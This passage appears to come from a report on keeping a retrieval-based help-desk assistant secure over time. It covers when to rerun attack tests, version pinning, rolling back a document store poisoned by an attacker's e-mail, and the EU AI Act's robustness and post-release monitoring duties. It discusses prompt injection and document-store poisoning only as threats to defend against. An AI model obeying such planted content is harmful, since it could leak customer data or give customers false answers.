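| A new document source, tool or permission | New attacks that use it |
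| An unusual number of blocked documents | Scores by source, then the checks for an attack |
| A newly published attack on a similar system | That attack, adapted to the help desk |
| Three months without any other trigger | Adaptive attacks by testers who have not seen the old ones |

The last trigger exists because attackers can improve even if the system stays the same. The three months are only an example, and Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency as an open question.

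Version pinning (requesting a fixed, dated version of a model) reduces the number of unplanned tests and lets the company test a new version before its customers use it. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that a model supplier's customers normally have no practical way to verify that it keeps serving the same model, and Together AI's redirection shows that a request for a named model can reach another one. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can control the version fully. In either case, pinning does not stop the documents, the questions or the attackers' methods from changing. It also keeps the old model's weaknesses, so a company that stayed on Opus 4.8 would miss Opus 5's greater resistance to injection.

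Rollback means returning to an earlier version after something goes wrong. For the help desk, the company could roll back the language model, the instructions, the filter's threshold and the document store. It has to restore the old index and its embedding model together, which it can't do if the supplier has withdrawn that model.

Rolling back the store has other drawbacks. Suppose an attacker's first e-mail arrived on 3 March and staff discovered it on 20 March. Restoring the copy from 1 March would remove the e-mail along with every genuine update since then, while a copy from 8 March would still contain the e-mail. If the company has recorded where each document came from, it can delete the attacker's messages and keep the rest. No rollback can recover a leaked address or correct answers customers have already received.

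### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to make them robust and to monitor them. Providers are mainly the companies that develop such systems and sell them or put them into service. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products (Annex I) or has certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment (Annex III). The router help desk would probably not be high-risk, but a retrieval-based assistant that assesses job applicants probably would be, under Annex III.

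Article 15 of the AI Act, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A provider that tested only before release would struggle to show that performance stayed consistent. Systems must also resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's outputs. The article lists poisoning of training data as one such attack but doesn't mention poisoning of a document store, though its general wording seems broad enough to cover both. It sets no maximum attack success rate.

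Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. The Act defines this as collecting and reviewing experience from use in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. It did not postpone the monitoring duty in Article 72, which keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists that duty as in force for providers of many Annex I products.

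The practical effect of Article 72 is less clear, because the regulation did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Systems already on the market when those rules start to apply will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. Providers therefore formally have a duty now, but regulators could probably enforce little of it before December 2027.

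Once the rules apply, a provider will also have to decide whether each later change is a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment. A change counts if it affects the system's compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that rents its language model therefore has good reason to include the supplier's expected updates in the first assessment.
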